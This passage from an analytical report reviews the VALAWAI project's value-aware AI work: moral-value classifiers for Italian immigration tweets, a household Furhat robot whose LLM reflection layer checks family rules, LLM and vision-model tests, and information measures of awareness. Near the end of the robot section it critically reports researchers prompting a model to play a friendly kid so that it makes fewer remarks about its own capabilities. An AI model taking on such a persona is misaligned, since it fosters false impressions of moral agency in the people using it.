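The subscript *m* stands for moral values and *t* for topics. Each *item* is a list of numbers describing the post, and each *user* is a list describing the person's preferences. The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when the lists have nothing in common. *D* adds random noise, which grows with *h*. The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1.

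Suppose Marta's moral profile is 0.6 care and 0.4 fairness, and her interests are 0.8 sea rescue and 0.2 asylum law. Ignoring noise, a post about sea rescue that appeals only to fairness scores 0.55 for moral values and 0.97 for topic. With *λ* = 0.8, the formula gives an overall score of 0.64. But according to the accompanying text, a larger *λ* gives more importance to topics, which contradicts the formula. If the text is right, the overall score is 0.89. A developer should check the code before setting *λ*.

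The score of 0.64 doesn't depend on what the post argues. The post could accuse a minister of cheating shipwrecked people of their rights, or rescue organisations of making money from migration. Both accusations are about sea rescue and appeal to fairness.

Someone has to enter Marta's profile by hand when the program starts. The VALAWAI team considers this ideal for simulations because researchers can control every detail of the user. It mentions deriving profiles from the behaviour of similar users as a possible extension. The component wasn't designed around real people's preferences, and no published test shows that anyone found its recommendations desirable.

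### Recommending the other side's posts

The team wants to counter polarisation by showing people posts from the opposing camp that come close to their own moral profile. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which runs to March 2025, the consortium says that its clustering result "will enable" such recommendations. In the Sony talk, from February 2025, the researchers list as future work a browser plug-in that would show users how well a post matches their values and suggest posts from the other side that have a good chance of leading to a positive exchange. The consortium was still setting up its planned experiments on the harmful effects of AI in the three use cases, so there was no test on real users by then.

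The similarity component ranks posts by how closely they match the user, so a feed built on it alone would tend to confirm the user's existing views. To avoid this, a developer would first have to select posts from the other camp, perhaps using the communities from the clustering study, and then rank them by moral similarity.

A bigger problem is that people can share a moral foundation and still disagree. In Stranisci and colleagues' collection, 264 replies express a moral concern and attack the message they answer, and 144 of these concern fairness/cheating. In one exchange, a user complains about the cost of a reception centre, and another replies that the League party stole far more. A program that matched people by their interest in fairness might show them each other's accusations.

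The clustering study also suggests that accounts on the right seldom invoke care, in which case few of their posts will fit Marta's profile. Those that do may be unusual, like the tweet in the collection that blames deaths at sea on people who encourage human trafficking. Such a post might help Marta understand that some opponents of immigration also worry about migrants' lives, but it might also mislead her about what most of them argue. The plug-in experiment would need to measure both effects, and whether people want to read the posts.

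### The moral observatory

The Sony team also built a prototype of a public observatory, a website for following how people argue about an issue. The program labels posts by moral values, extracts keywords, groups the posts into viewpoints and measures toxicity. In the team's design, a visitor chooses a topic and sees the main viewpoints and which of them oppose each other. CORDIS lists the release of an internet platform and a software library as a deliverable called *Moral observatory platform and library*.

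An observatory is a more cautious use of the classifier than a plug-in because it describes thousands of posts at once. Labelling errors in both directions partly cancel out in the totals, whereas a plug-in shows individual mistakes to the user. The errors won't cancel out if they are systematic, for example if the classifier overuses one label for one camp.

The published analyses cover posts only up to 2022. An observatory of current debate needs a steady supply of new posts, but Twitter, now X, ended free access for researchers in 2023. The design also shows the sixth pair, liberty/oppression, which the released classifier can't detect.

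### Learning what a community forbids

According to the European Innovation Council's profile of the project, value-aware AI would support moderation on social media. The Sony studies describe debates but do not decide whether a post may stay online. The project's work closest to moderation comes from the IIIA. *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2021) addresses the problem that members of a community may interpret the same rule differently.

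Their case was Wikipedia's rule against vandalism, and they trained logistic model trees on Wikipedia edits. A logistic model tree sorts edits using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the edit deletes most of a page. The answers determine which weighted sum of the edit's features it uses to calculate the probability of vandalism. A person who broke the rule can learn which features of her edit counted against her. Somebody who removed a long section to correct it could see that the deletion triggered the warning, and explain why she did it.

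The work started before VALAWAI, and CORDIS lists several later papers by the same group among the project's publications. The group first used decision trees on edits described by features, and later used sentences and language models fine-tuned with adapters. In the 2023 paper on adapters, the group tested its method on a small set of Wikipedia interactions, looking for violations of a norm against hate speech. The method performed better when it also learned from other communities, which matters for new communities that have few labelled violations of their own.

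Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer also tested whether explanations change people's minds in *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (2024). They showed participants racist and misogynistic sentences with one of three visual explanations of the model's decision. None of the layouts significantly changed how participants judged the sentences, but the explanations did prompt participants to correct the model when they disagreed with it, providing the feedback a system needs to learn from its community.

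This is a better basis for moderation than counting moral foundations, because the program learns the rule that moderators actually apply. But it learns only what the community treats as a violation, not the value behind the rule. In the forum example, it would learn to punish the friendly nickname too, and the reflective layer would still have to detect the mistake.

### Counting "misleading" votes

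Clara Pretus, who also worked on the project's contract-based model of moral judgement, studied why people share false political claims and how to discourage it. Her experiments, which don't use AI, test what happens when a platform appeals to people's values and group loyalties.

*The role of political devotion in sharing partisan misinformation and resistance to fact-checking*, which CORDIS also lists, covers 1,609 conservatives and far-right supporters in the United States and Spain, and brain scans of 36 far-right supporters in Spain. The far-right supporters in Spain and the Republicans who identified strongly with Trump were more likely than other conservatives to share misinformation, especially when it involved their sacred values, such as those related to immigration. Fact-checks and reminders to think about accuracy had little effect on the far-right supporters.

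Pretus, Javeed and colleagues (2024), in *The Misleading count*, then tried an approach based on group norms. They displayed, next to a post's "Like" count, how many people had marked the post as misleading. In three preregistered experiments, with 1,709 participants in the United States and 804 in the United Kingdom, the count reduced people's reported likelihood of sharing inaccurate posts on partisan issues by 25% compared with a control group. A reminder to consider accuracy reduced it by only 5%. The count worked better when it came from members of the participant's own party in the United States, but not in the less polarised United Kingdom. Extreme partisans also responded to the count.

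Participants in these experiments reported what they would share, which may differ from what they do share when friends are watching. On a real platform, partisans could also mark accurate posts as misleading to hurt the other side, and a count of those marks from a reader's own party would then make the false label more convincing. Still, the experiments give stronger evidence of an effect on people than anything published about the classifier, the plug-in or the observatory. A test of the plug-in could use the same design, with a control group and a rival intervention for comparison.

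### From moral words to values

The classifier detects only that a text uses the language of a certain moral concern, and that language can fail to reflect the author's values in several ways.

Stranisci and colleagues describe a tweet in the training data that calls for the death penalty for all Muslims. They label it care/harm with a prescriptive focus because its author recommends violating the principle of care. This annotation rule is defensible, and they introduced the focus label partly to capture such toxic speech. But VALAWAI's documentation explains "prescriptive" as highlighting a virtue, so a developer who relied on it would record the tweet as praise for caring.

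People also use moral words without making a moral claim. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which presents a collection of moralising passages in German texts, reports that moral terms often appear in neutral reporting. It counts a passage as moralising only if the passage links a moral value to a demand and to the people involved. This matters for the tweet studies because about 87% of the tweets came from news outlets. If a newspaper quotes a minister who wants to put Italians first, the classifier may detect loyalty in the headline even though the newspaper takes no position.

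How often someone tweets about a value is also a poor measure of how important it is to them. Someone may tweet about cheating every day because it annoys her and never mention her children, who matter more to her. A moral vector built from her tweets describes what she argues about in public. Using it as her value system would repeat the mistake of the train study, where choices that may have reflected a low income looked like a preference for thrift.

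The classifier also provides no way to judge an outcome. The alignment calculator needs a formula, which can't be worked out from the fact that a debate is 40% about fairness, and the two sides in the Italian debate would write different formulas. The classifier could still help at an earlier stage by showing a community which concerns its members raise most often, so they can discuss what each one means to them.

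### One topic, one language, one platform

VALAWAI limits the classifier to Italian Twitter posts about immigration. Stranisci and colleagues had warned that moral language on one topic hardly generalises to another. *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) presents a method for studying why. For each of the seven topics in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, it lists the words a classifier relies on most to identify each moral concept, so that people can compare the lists. In the Italian collection, words typical of fairness/cheating include the names of a pensions minister and the national pension agency, which would be of little use in classifying posts about vaccines.

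The platform matters too. The Sony team's design for the plug-in shows a Facebook feed, but the classifier was trained on tweets. *MoralBERT* (2024), which presents a model for English posts, also concludes that generalising across platforms needs more work.

Changing the detector can change the findings. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) introduced a language model that beat earlier methods in AUC by 4–12% on the kinds of text it was trained on and by up to 17% on other collections. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random post that expresses a foundation above one that doesn't. The researchers then repeated an earlier study of posts in which people ask Reddit users to judge their conflicts. The earlier study, which used a dictionary of moral words, found that judgements about roommates were mostly about care, but with the new model they were mostly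 about fairness. The Sony team's conclusions about the Italian left and right could be just as sensitive to the choice of detector, and rerunning the clustering with another one would be an easy way to check.

These models are now outdated, as is the BERT design behind VALAWAI's classifier. A developer can now ask a large language model to label a post in almost any language without training it on the topic. *MFTCXplain* (2025) tests how well this works on 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. The models had to decide whether a tweet was hate speech, name its most prominent moral value and give the words that justified the choice. They did well on hate speech, with F1 scores of up to about 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but scored below 0.35 on the moral labels. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) continues this work with Portuguese comments,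 each with moral labels and the words that justify them. Some of its prompts ask for hate speech alone, and others ask for the moral value as well.

Language models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the strongest current ones would probably score higher on the moral labels. It is hard to predict how much higher, because a model can score low by misreading tweets or by choosing labels that another annotator would also have chosen. When annotators agree as little as they did on the Italian tweets, researchers could learn more by asking the people who wrote the posts what they meant.

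## Robots that follow household values

Abbo and Belpaeme explain why a home robot needs to respond to people's values with the example of a host who tells visitors, "You can remove your shoes if you want." Some visitors are glad to, while others feel uncomfortable and have to decide whether the host means it. Abbo and Belpaeme's group at Ghent designs VALAWAI's robot software, while researchers at the Italian Institute of Technology study how people perceive robots that seem to act morally.

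The robot team writes a household's values as ordinary sentences and has a language model interpret them. The hospital team instead looks for formulas, and the social media team trained a classifier.

### What people asked of a home robot

The Ghent group began by consulting potential users. *Users’ Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2023) describes four focus groups with 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29. A facilitator explained value awareness through examples, such as a vacuuming robot that goes quiet when its owner makes an important call. The participants then designed twelve robots of their own and discussed what could go wrong with them.

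Nine of the twelve designs had an owner or administrator responsible for the robot. Four included permissions that let other people give certain orders. One participant suggested that the robot should ask for reasons when orders conflict. If one person tells it to clear the table and another tells it not to, it might learn that the second person wants another glass of water.

The participants worried most that a robot would break its rules and hurt someone. Privacy was their second concern, and several wanted the robot to process all its data at home instead of sending it to outside services. They also expected the robot to keep secrets from people who shouldn't know them and to break bad news tactfully.

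Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might clash with their values and are therefore unconcerned. The sessions are weak evidence for this. Before the facilitator brought up values, the participants had only listed tasks for robots, and cleaning is a natural task to list. When the facilitator asked about risks, they raised many concerns.

### One exchange with the robot

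Furhat, made by Furhat Robotics, is a robot head with a projected face, microphones, speakers and a camera. According to VALAWAI's *Furhat Interface*, the toolbox component uses only the robot's audio, not its camera, face recognition, facial expressions or head movements.

Suppose a family has put the robot in its living room with a list of values that includes "do not smoke in the house", an example from VALAWAI's documentation. The guest, Tom, and his conversation are invented:

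1. Tom asks the robot for an ashtray. The robot turns his speech into text, the Furhat component (C0) publishes the text, and the MOV passes it on.
2. The dialogue manager (C1) chooses a reply. As VALAWAI's *LLM dialogue manager* explains, its language model works from the conversation so far, the latest input and any reflections it has received. It has received none yet, so it suggests that Tom use a saucer.
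3. The robot reads the reply aloud.
4. The reflection component (C2), described in VALAWAI's *LLM Reflection*, receives the dialogue and compares it with the family's list. Its language model writes a short text, such as "The guest wants to smoke, which is not allowed indoors. Suggest the garden."
5. Tom asks for a lighter. The dialogue manager now has the reflection, so it replies that there is a lighter by the back door and that people smoke in the garden.

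This pair of components comes closer than any other in the toolbox to the design in which C2 steers C1. Unlike the e-mail replier, the dialogue manager accepts reflections as input. VALAWAI defines a reflection as "a short text used to control other components", but "control" is too strong, because the text may have little effect on the dialogue manager's language model.

As in the e-mail demonstration, VALAWAI describes no step that makes the reply wait for C2, so each correction probably arrives one reply late. It does Tom no harm to hear about the garden a moment later, but if he had asked where the family keeps its safe, the robot could have told him before the reflection arrived. A developer could make the dialogue manager wait, but each reply would then take two consecutive runs of a language model.

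The list of values is fixed in the component's configuration and is the same for everyone. VALAWAI leaves values that vary over time or by speaker to future work. A developer can assign an identifier to the person speaking, but the component doesn't use face recognition, so the robot can't tell by itself whether it is talking to Tom or to the family. The focus groups wanted a robot that makes this distinction. *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation* (2025) presents part of a solution, a Furhat system that combines voice direction, speaker separation and face tracking to talk with two people at once.

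### Two reasons for using sentences

VALAWAI gives two reasons for writing these values as text. The first is that people at home often express values as rules, like the one about smoking. The second is that the developers can do without a strict reasoning system, because VALAWAI argues that such rules don't involve complex concepts such as justice or freedom, and that a mistake is less serious than in a self-driving car.

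The second reason is that conversations at home are unstructured and cover many situations. A language model can handle them, and since the component uses one to write its reflections, it is natural to write the values as text too.

Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues also argue, in *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, that modelling values explicitly is impractical because it requires defining them, working out how they affect one another, and connecting them to real objects and events. They call the theoretical part of this work "colossal" and the technical part unmanageable. The uHelp taxonomy supports their point, because one value in one app needed several conditions, and the published formula for one of those conditions was wrong.

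Another advantage of sentences, which VALAWAI doesn't mention, is that anyone in the family can read the list and correct it. They can add "vaping counts as smoking" themselves, whereas adding it to the uHelp taxonomy would take an engineer. But until someone adds that sentence, the language model decides whether vaping counts, and the family will find out what it decided only when a guest asks.

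### Testing language models on everyday situations

Before building on language models, the researchers tested how people judge the models' answers to everyday questions. In an evaluation dated June 2023, they gave five models 20 situations in a home, such as a guest asking whether there is a safe. The models received no instructions about values and no extra training. Each model answered every question three times, and three people each answered every question once. The researchers kept only the first sentence of each answer.

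They then recruited 300 raters online and kept the 222 who passed a control question. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how much sense it made and how much they agreed with it. The researchers used agreement as an indirect measure of value alignment. Each person who rated a model's answers also chose between a set of answers from that model and a set from a human.

| Who answered | Makes sense | Agreement | Raters who preferred the model |
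|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.00 | 8.19 | 30 of 37 |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 8.87 | 8.23 | 28 of 40 |
| Three people | 8.72 | 7.67 | – |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 8.55 | 7.93 | 22 of 30 |
| LLaMA-2 (Meta) | 6.54 | 5.25 | 7 of 41 |
| BLOOM (open research model) | 6.27 | 4.65 | 4 of 34 |

Either the date or a model's name is probably wrong, because Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023.

The stronger models did much better than the weaker ones. When a guest asked about the family's finances, GPT-3 politely replied that the subject was not appropriate. One of LLaMA-2's answers was "I slap him in his nose", and BLOOM replied that the family was known as the poorest in the neighbourhood.

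The scores are limited evidence of how GPT-4 compares with people, because the human answers came from three people who answered briefly. One of them would have told the guest "I don't know". Raters may have preferred GPT-4 because its answers were more detailed.

Agreement also measures how popular an answer is, and a household's rules need not be popular. In one situation, a child asks for a snack that the mother has forbidden. One of the three people, a 67-year-old man, would have sided with the child. Most raters would probably consider this wrong, but it may be normal in a family with an indulgent grandfather. Abbo and colleagues mention that breaking spaghetti before cooking is frowned upon in Italy but seen as convenient in the United States, and that most models default to the American view.

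A robot with a list of values has to follow the rules of the house it is in. A better test would therefore include unusual rules, such as requiring guests to keep their shoes on, and measure how often the robot follows them when its training data favours the opposite. None of the Ghent group's experiments included the reflection component or a household's list.

The companies have since replaced these models, but repeating the test on current ones would reveal little. GPT-4's answers already scored 9 out of 10 for making sense, higher than the human answers, so a stronger model could hardly score better.

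### Giving the robot a camera

In the next experiment, described in *I Was Blind but Now I See*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2023) connected a Furhat robot to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The program sends the model a camera frame every five seconds and inserts it into the conversation in order of arrival. Images make the prompt long and slow to process, so when it contains four frames, the program has a model replace up to three of the oldest with a short description. When the researchers sent a frame only when the user spoke, the replies focused too much on the picture.

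They reported six conversations:

| Setting | What the system did |
|---|---|
| Lab, dark outside | Asked about the user's work and advised against working late |
| Kitchen counter | Suggested things to cook |
| Kitchen, coffee machine | Worked out what "this" meant in "can you help me with this?" and explained the machine |
| Home entrance, user in a rain jacket | Asked whether it was raining |
| Bathroom, user lying on the floor | Offered advice, in a calm voice |
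| Bedroom, user holding a jacket and a T-shirt | Identified the hood and recommended the jacket for the rain |

The researchers chose these highlights themselves, without independent raters or a comparison system. Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge that they still need a rigorous evaluation of whether people find the conversations engaging. They also report that replies took about one second in the morning but up to seven seconds towards noon, probably because OpenAI's servers were busier. The system couldn't follow gestures, didn't remember earlier conversations and sometimes lost track of the user's goal.

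In its periodic report, the consortium presents this system as the main advance of its robot use case. But the system has no list of values and no reflecting layer. The released Furhat component also doesn't use the camera, so the released robot could not apply the rule against smoking if Tom lit a cigarette without speaking.

The camera also conflicts with what the focus groups asked for. The system sends images to an outside company, and two of the six sessions took place in a bathroom and a bedroom. A family that wants to keep its images at home needs a model that runs on its own computer, and the research group tested several such models in its next paper.

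### What vision models notice

In *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) compared four versions of LLaVA, which users can run themselves, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They selected the models in May 2024 and tested them on twelve AI-generated pictures of homes. Ten contained something that might relate to people's values, such as a man smoking near a child, and two were meant as ordinary scenes, such as a cat asleep in the sun.

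Fourteen researchers and professors named what was relevant in each picture, and their most common answer became the reference. Each model was then prompted three times per picture to name the element that needs attention, or to answer "none" if nothing was relevant.

The largest LLaVA matched the reference in 42% of its answers, compared with 33% for GPT-4o and 14% for the weakest LLaVA. The differences between the models were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). In the worst failure, a model shown a man crying in the shower responded that a clean bathroom is important.

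The scores are low partly because the reference, people's most common answer to each picture, was poor. For the picture of a dog that had been sick on the carpet, only five of the fourteen people gave the most common answer, that the dog was ill, so most people did not match the reference themselves. For the picture of a family absorbed in their phones, the most common answer was that the image was deformed.

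Roughly 57 of the 180 answers matched the reference. Abbo and Belpaeme found that about 30% of the mismatches were better than the reference. When a woman had slipped in the bathroom, for instance, most people just pointed to her, while most models expressed concern for her health. Counting the better answers as successes would raise the total to about 94, or 52%.

GPT-4o's "none" answers are more worrying for a home robot. It gave 15 of them in 36 answers, but only six of the 36 concerned the two ordinary scenes. So at least nine times, it found nothing relevant in a picture that the researchers had designed to contain something relevant.

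Vision models have improved greatly since May 2024, so these figures don't describe current ones. But newer models are not uniformly reliable on moral questions. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) studies the "fragile morality" of vision models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. In one comparison across 13 moral themes, four versions of Qwen3-VL, from smallest to largest, averaged 18.7, 16.3, 7.6 and 23.3. A developer can't assume that a larger version will behave like the smaller one she tested.

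### Are the stakes at home low?

The first reason for using text holds only if mistakes at home are minor. This is mostly true for the released robot, a Furhat, which is a tabletop robotic head. It can't drop a pan or lock a door, and the worst it can do is say the wrong thing.

The Ghent group's own scenarios are more serious, and include a person lying on a bathroom floor, a woman taking many medicines, and a pot boiling over. Some models suggested monitoring the woman in case of an overdose. Reliable monitoring would be valuable, but it would be dangerous for a family to depend on a robot that might miss an overdose. Abbo and colleagues say the limitations of LLMs make them inappropriate for life-or-death situations, which can include a fall in the bathroom. Five of the twelve robots from the focus groups had health or security functions, so some future users would expect help in such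 a case.

Values at home aren't always simple either. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed research on people's worries about robots and had two focus groups of ethics experts check the resulting list of 26 concerns. The concerns fall under eight values, including privacy, autonomy, equity and dignity. These values are as abstract as justice and freedom, which VALAWAI says don't come up at home. A grandfather who wants to smoke in his own room could fairly object that the rule restricts his freedom.

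The second reason is stronger. The rule against smoking doesn't mention ashtrays, saucers or lighters, and a programmer could never list every way of raising the subject. A language model can connect Tom's question to the rule because it has learned what people use ashtrays for. Khamassi and colleagues doubt that this is enough in general, because they think a system must be able to reason about people's intentions to recognise situations that put human values at risk. Tom's intention is obvious, but a visitor who asks in a friendly way when the family goes on holiday may be harder to interpret.

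A developer could therefore combine the two approaches. Text suits rules about shoes and smoking, where a mistake is merely awkward. For the few serious matters, simple measures are safer than any reflection by the language model. The surest way to keep the safe's location from guests is to leave it out of everything the model reads, and a conventional fall detector can call for help without interpreting a conversation.

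### A reflecting layer trained on data

The consortium argues that alignment by curated data is insufficient, but both models in its robot learned what smoking, guests and politeness are from data. VALAWAI says that the dialogue manager's model is also fine-tuned for conversation, meaning it is trained further on selected examples. The Ghent researchers' proposed improvements also involve fine-tuning. In the vision paper they recommend using datasets that emphasise value-laden situations, and in their later plan they aim to reduce cultural bias through fine-tuning and better prompts.

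VALAWAI can reply that people can still read the family's list and each of the robot's reflections, which one component sends to another as text. An ordinary chatbot may lack such explicit records. If the robot tells Tom to go into the garden, someone can look up which reflection came before the reply.

That reflection might still not be the reason for the reply. Abbo and colleagues call a language model's explanation a "semblance of explainability". Because the two components are separate, a developer can check by deleting the reflection and rerunning the exchange several times to allow for chance variation in the replies. If the robot sends Tom into the garden just as often without the reflection, the reflection did not cause the reply.

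A similar comparison would show whether the reflecting layer is worth having. The simplest alternative is to put the family's list directly into the dialogue manager's instructions. This needs one language model instead of two, and the rule would apply from Tom's first question. The separate layer is justified only if it catches problems that the single model misses. It might, because its model only has to check for broken rules and doesn't also have to keep up a pleasant conversation. But if both components use similar models, they are likely to miss the same problems.

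In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme accept that relying only on language models is a limitation because the models' reasoning can't be verified. They are considering a formal model of values as an alternative, citing the alignment method of Sierra and colleagues. A formal model would bring back the definitions and rule bases that the group called unmanageable. They also plan to study how value awareness affects the experience of users from varied backgrounds, with attention to cultural differences.

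### Moral stories about robots

Abbo and Belpaeme write in their focus group paper that people assume a robot has values even if nobody programmed any. They say people largely automatically adopt the "intentional stance" towards social robots. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined this term for explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires, as when somebody says that a cat wants to go out.

Ziggy O'Reilly, Serena Marchesi and Agnieszka Wykowska studied how stories about robots affect these judgements. CORDIS lists several of their papers, including one titled after its main finding, *Moral Narratives of Robots Increase the Likelihood of Adopting the Intentional Stance*.

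O'Reilly's experiments start from a pattern the philosopher Joshua Knobe discovered. If a company's boss approves a profitable plan without caring that it will damage the environment, people tend to say he did the damage on purpose, but if the plan will help the environment, they tend to say he didn't help on purpose. O'Reilly adapted such stories to compare a human with a robot. Beforehand, some participants read a description of a humanoid robot and others looked at pictures of one. A second set of stories didn't mention what the character thought or wanted.

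| Stories | Judgements of intention | Judgements of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| With mental states | Human: higher for harm than for benefit. Robot: no difference | After a written description: higher for harm, for both. After pictures: no difference for the robot |
| Without mental states | Higher for benefit than for harm, for both | More praise for benefit than blame for harm, for both |

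In the first set, people who had read about the robot held it more responsible for harm but didn't consider the harm more intentional. The stories also made participants more inclined to take the intentional stance towards the robot, possibly by describing its thoughts. Without those descriptions, the pattern reversed. O'Reilly suggests that people then default to charitable explanations. How a robot is described can therefore change how much people blame it for the same act.

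*You Did That on Purpose!* reports a related result from an independent team. Participants showed Knobe's pattern when judging a human or an android, a robot built to look human, but not when judging a humanoid robot. Furhat's projected face can take different forms, so the face a family chooses might affect whether they think the robot acts intentionally.

These findings don't prove that people are deceived. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can adopt the intentional stance towards a robot without believing that it really has beliefs, and that few experiments have studied whether people think robots really have minds. Someone can say that the robot wants Tom to go outside just as she might say that her car doesn't want to start.

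But people do assign moral responsibility to machines. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared a robot pilot with a human one in experiments in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants judged the act about equally wrong in both cases. They gave the two pilots clearly different responsibility ratings, but the robot's average was still above the midpoint of the scale. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* warns that nobody may be properly held to account for harm if people see robots as more intentional when they associate the robots with bad actions.

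### A robot that only appears to hold values

If the robot reveals where the family keeps its safe, the family might blame it for being indiscreet. It would be more useful to ask who left the rule off the list, who chose the language model and why the reflection came too late. The family could also make the opposite mistake and trust the robot too much. If it kindly tells Tom that smoking is bad for his lungs, they may assume that it cares about their health and would warn them about a pan on fire, but the released version can't see the kitchen.

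Some of the project's design choices encourage these impressions. In the vision system, the researchers instructed the model to impersonate a friendly kid, partly because this reduced its disclaimers and its remarks about its own capabilities. When a fault left the model without pictures, it correctly suggested that something was wrong, and the researchers counted this as breaking out of character. Such remarks remind people that they are talking to a program. One of the project's deliverables on CORDIS is a report on the best strategies "to support human perception of AI systems as moral agents", which is hard to reconcile with the consortium's warning about users' false impressions of AI.

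The reflection component lets the robot speak more honestly, because each value on the list comes from a person. The robot could say "The family doesn't allow smoking indoors" instead of "I'd rather you didn't smoke", and Tom would then know whom to ask for an exception. O'Reilly's participants read stories and didn't talk to robots, so the effect of such wording would need a separate test.

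## Testing for value awareness, and the project's reported progress

A robot can seem to hold values without holding any, so the VALAWAI consortium needed to test the system as well as people's impressions of it. Its periodic report on CORDIS lists five measures:

- integration of components, using conditional mutual information (CMI), a quantity from information theory
- each component's contribution to awareness, using CMI and an analysis of functional connectivity
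- alignment of norms with values
- large language models for assessing values in social robots
- users' perception of value awareness, using experiments

The first two concern the system's internal workings and whether information about values reaches the component that makes decisions. The last three build on the project's work on tax rules, household situations and people's reactions to robots.

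### Conditional mutual information

Suppose that a component receives messages from two others. CMI is the amount that one sender's messages reveal about the receiver's output to somebody who already has the other sender's messages. Prevedello, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *Notes on Measures for Information Access in Neuroscience and AI Systems*, give a formula that can be rearranged as

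I(X;Y|Z) = [H(X,Z) − H(Z)] − [H(X,Y,Z) − H(Y,Z)]

where X is the receiver's output, Y comes from the sender and Z from the other source. The first bracket is the uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who has Z, and the second is what remains for somebody who has both Y and Z. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits.

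A staircase lamp with two switches is a small test case. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions, and people set each switch at random.

| Upstairs switch (Y) | Downstairs switch (Z) | Lamp (X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lamp is on half the time whatever the position of the upstairs switch. X and Y are therefore independent fair bits, and the ordinary mutual information between them is

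I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

Each column is the exclusive or (xor) of the other two, meaning that it is 1 when they differ, so Z = X xor Y. Any two columns determine the third, so every pair has an entropy of 2 bits, and so do all three together:

I(X;Y|Z) = (2 − 1) − (2 − 2) = 1 bit.

Someone who sees the upstairs switch can tell whether the lamp is on only if they have also seen the downstairs switch. Without the condition on Z, an engineer would conclude that the upstairs switch has nothing to do with the lamp.

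CMI can also miss a component that matters. Suppose two smoke detectors always agree and either can set off an alarm. Given one detector's signal, the other adds no information about the alarm, so both have a CMI of 0 with it. A developer who removed both for that reason would have no working alarm. Shapley values, which the toolbox uses to divide credit among norms, would give each detector half the credit.

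### Which connections matter

Prevedello and colleagues set out to measure access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information that a system can use in reasoning and in controlling action and speech. They leave subjective experience aside. Their paper distinguishes three kinds of connectivity:

| Connectivity | What it traces | In the brain | In software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Where information can flow | Nerve fibres between regions | Connections set by the design |
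| Functional | Where the receiver uses new information | Regions whose activity varies together | Connections with a CMI above 0 |
| Operational | The path that one input takes | Chain reactions of neurons | Components that one message activates |

For VALAWAI's software, the structural map is the MOV's list of connections. In their 2025 talk, Prevedello and colleagues propose calculating the CMI of each connection to recover the functional map, which would show which components the system actually uses. For example, a C2 analyser in the e-mail demonstration that receives copies of the replies but sends nothing back would not affect them, however good its judgements were.

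Operational connectivity remains a proposal. Neuroscientists describe chain reactions of neurons with a branching coefficient, the average number of further neurons that each active neuron sets off. When the coefficient is well above 1, activity spreads through the whole network, and when it is well below 1, activity dies out. Prevedello and colleagues suggest using similar statistics for software, and say that a message circulating endlessly between the same components might indicate a conflict. They say the analysis makes sense only where components switch on and off unpredictably. It would therefore reveal little about the e-mail demonstration, where every message takes the same route.

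### A trial on 171,067 tweets

The researchers tried CMI on a simulated recommender with four components: a text preprocessor, a topic detector, a moral value detector and a scorer that rates how well a post suits a user. All four have counterparts in the toolbox. They wanted to find out how much the scorer's output depends on the moral value detector beyond what the topic detector already supplies.

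They split the tweets into 171 batches of 1,000 and calculated the CMI for each batch under 90 settings, which combined six values of the weight *λ*, five levels of noise on the moral input and three invented users. In this paper, a larger *λ* gives more weight to moral values, as in the toolbox documentation's formula.

CMI was 0 when *λ* was 0, rose with *λ* and fell as the noise increased. With little noise, it was higher for a user who cared about a single moral category than for one who weighted all six equally. This is plausible, since for the second user a tweet purely about care and a tweet purely about loyalty get the same moral score, 0.41. Prevedello and colleagues conclude that designers could use CMI to choose settings. CMI was highest at *λ* = 1, where the scorer ignores topics, but it was only slightly lower at 0.5 and 0.7, so they consider those values acceptable.

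The rise with *λ* is odd, because in theory CMI should hardly depend on *λ* as long as it is above 0. CMI takes the topic detector's output as given, which fixes the topic's share of the score. Marta's post about sea rescue scored 0.55 for moral values and 0.97 for topic. Its overall score is 0.64 with *λ* = 0.8 and 0.93 with *λ* = 0.1. In both cases, anyone who has the topic score can subtract its share and divide by *λ* to recover 0.55, so the two overall scores carry the same information about moral values. At *λ* = 0.1, however, the moral-value score would rarely change which post Marta sees first.

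The gradual rise probably comes from how the researchers estimated CMI. They smoothed each batch of 1,000 observations, each with 33 numbers: 26 for topics, six for moral categories and one for the final score. If they smoothed over all 33, the rule they cite spreads every observation over about 0.8 of a standard deviation in each direction, which blurs the topic's share and hides small moral effects. Their advice on *λ* therefore depends on the estimator, and they do mention that estimation gets harder as the number of variables grows.

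A simpler way for a developer to find out how much the moral detector matters is to disconnect it and count how many recommendations change. The MOV allows this because it can disable a connection on request. Most brain research doesn't have this option. In their discussion of structural connections, Prevedello and colleagues write that researchers establish cause and effect through interventions, which are generally impossible.

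This simulation is the closest the project's published work has come to measuring the awareness of a VALAWAI system. There is no published CMI result for a finished application, such as the hospital demonstration or the robot.

### High integration without values

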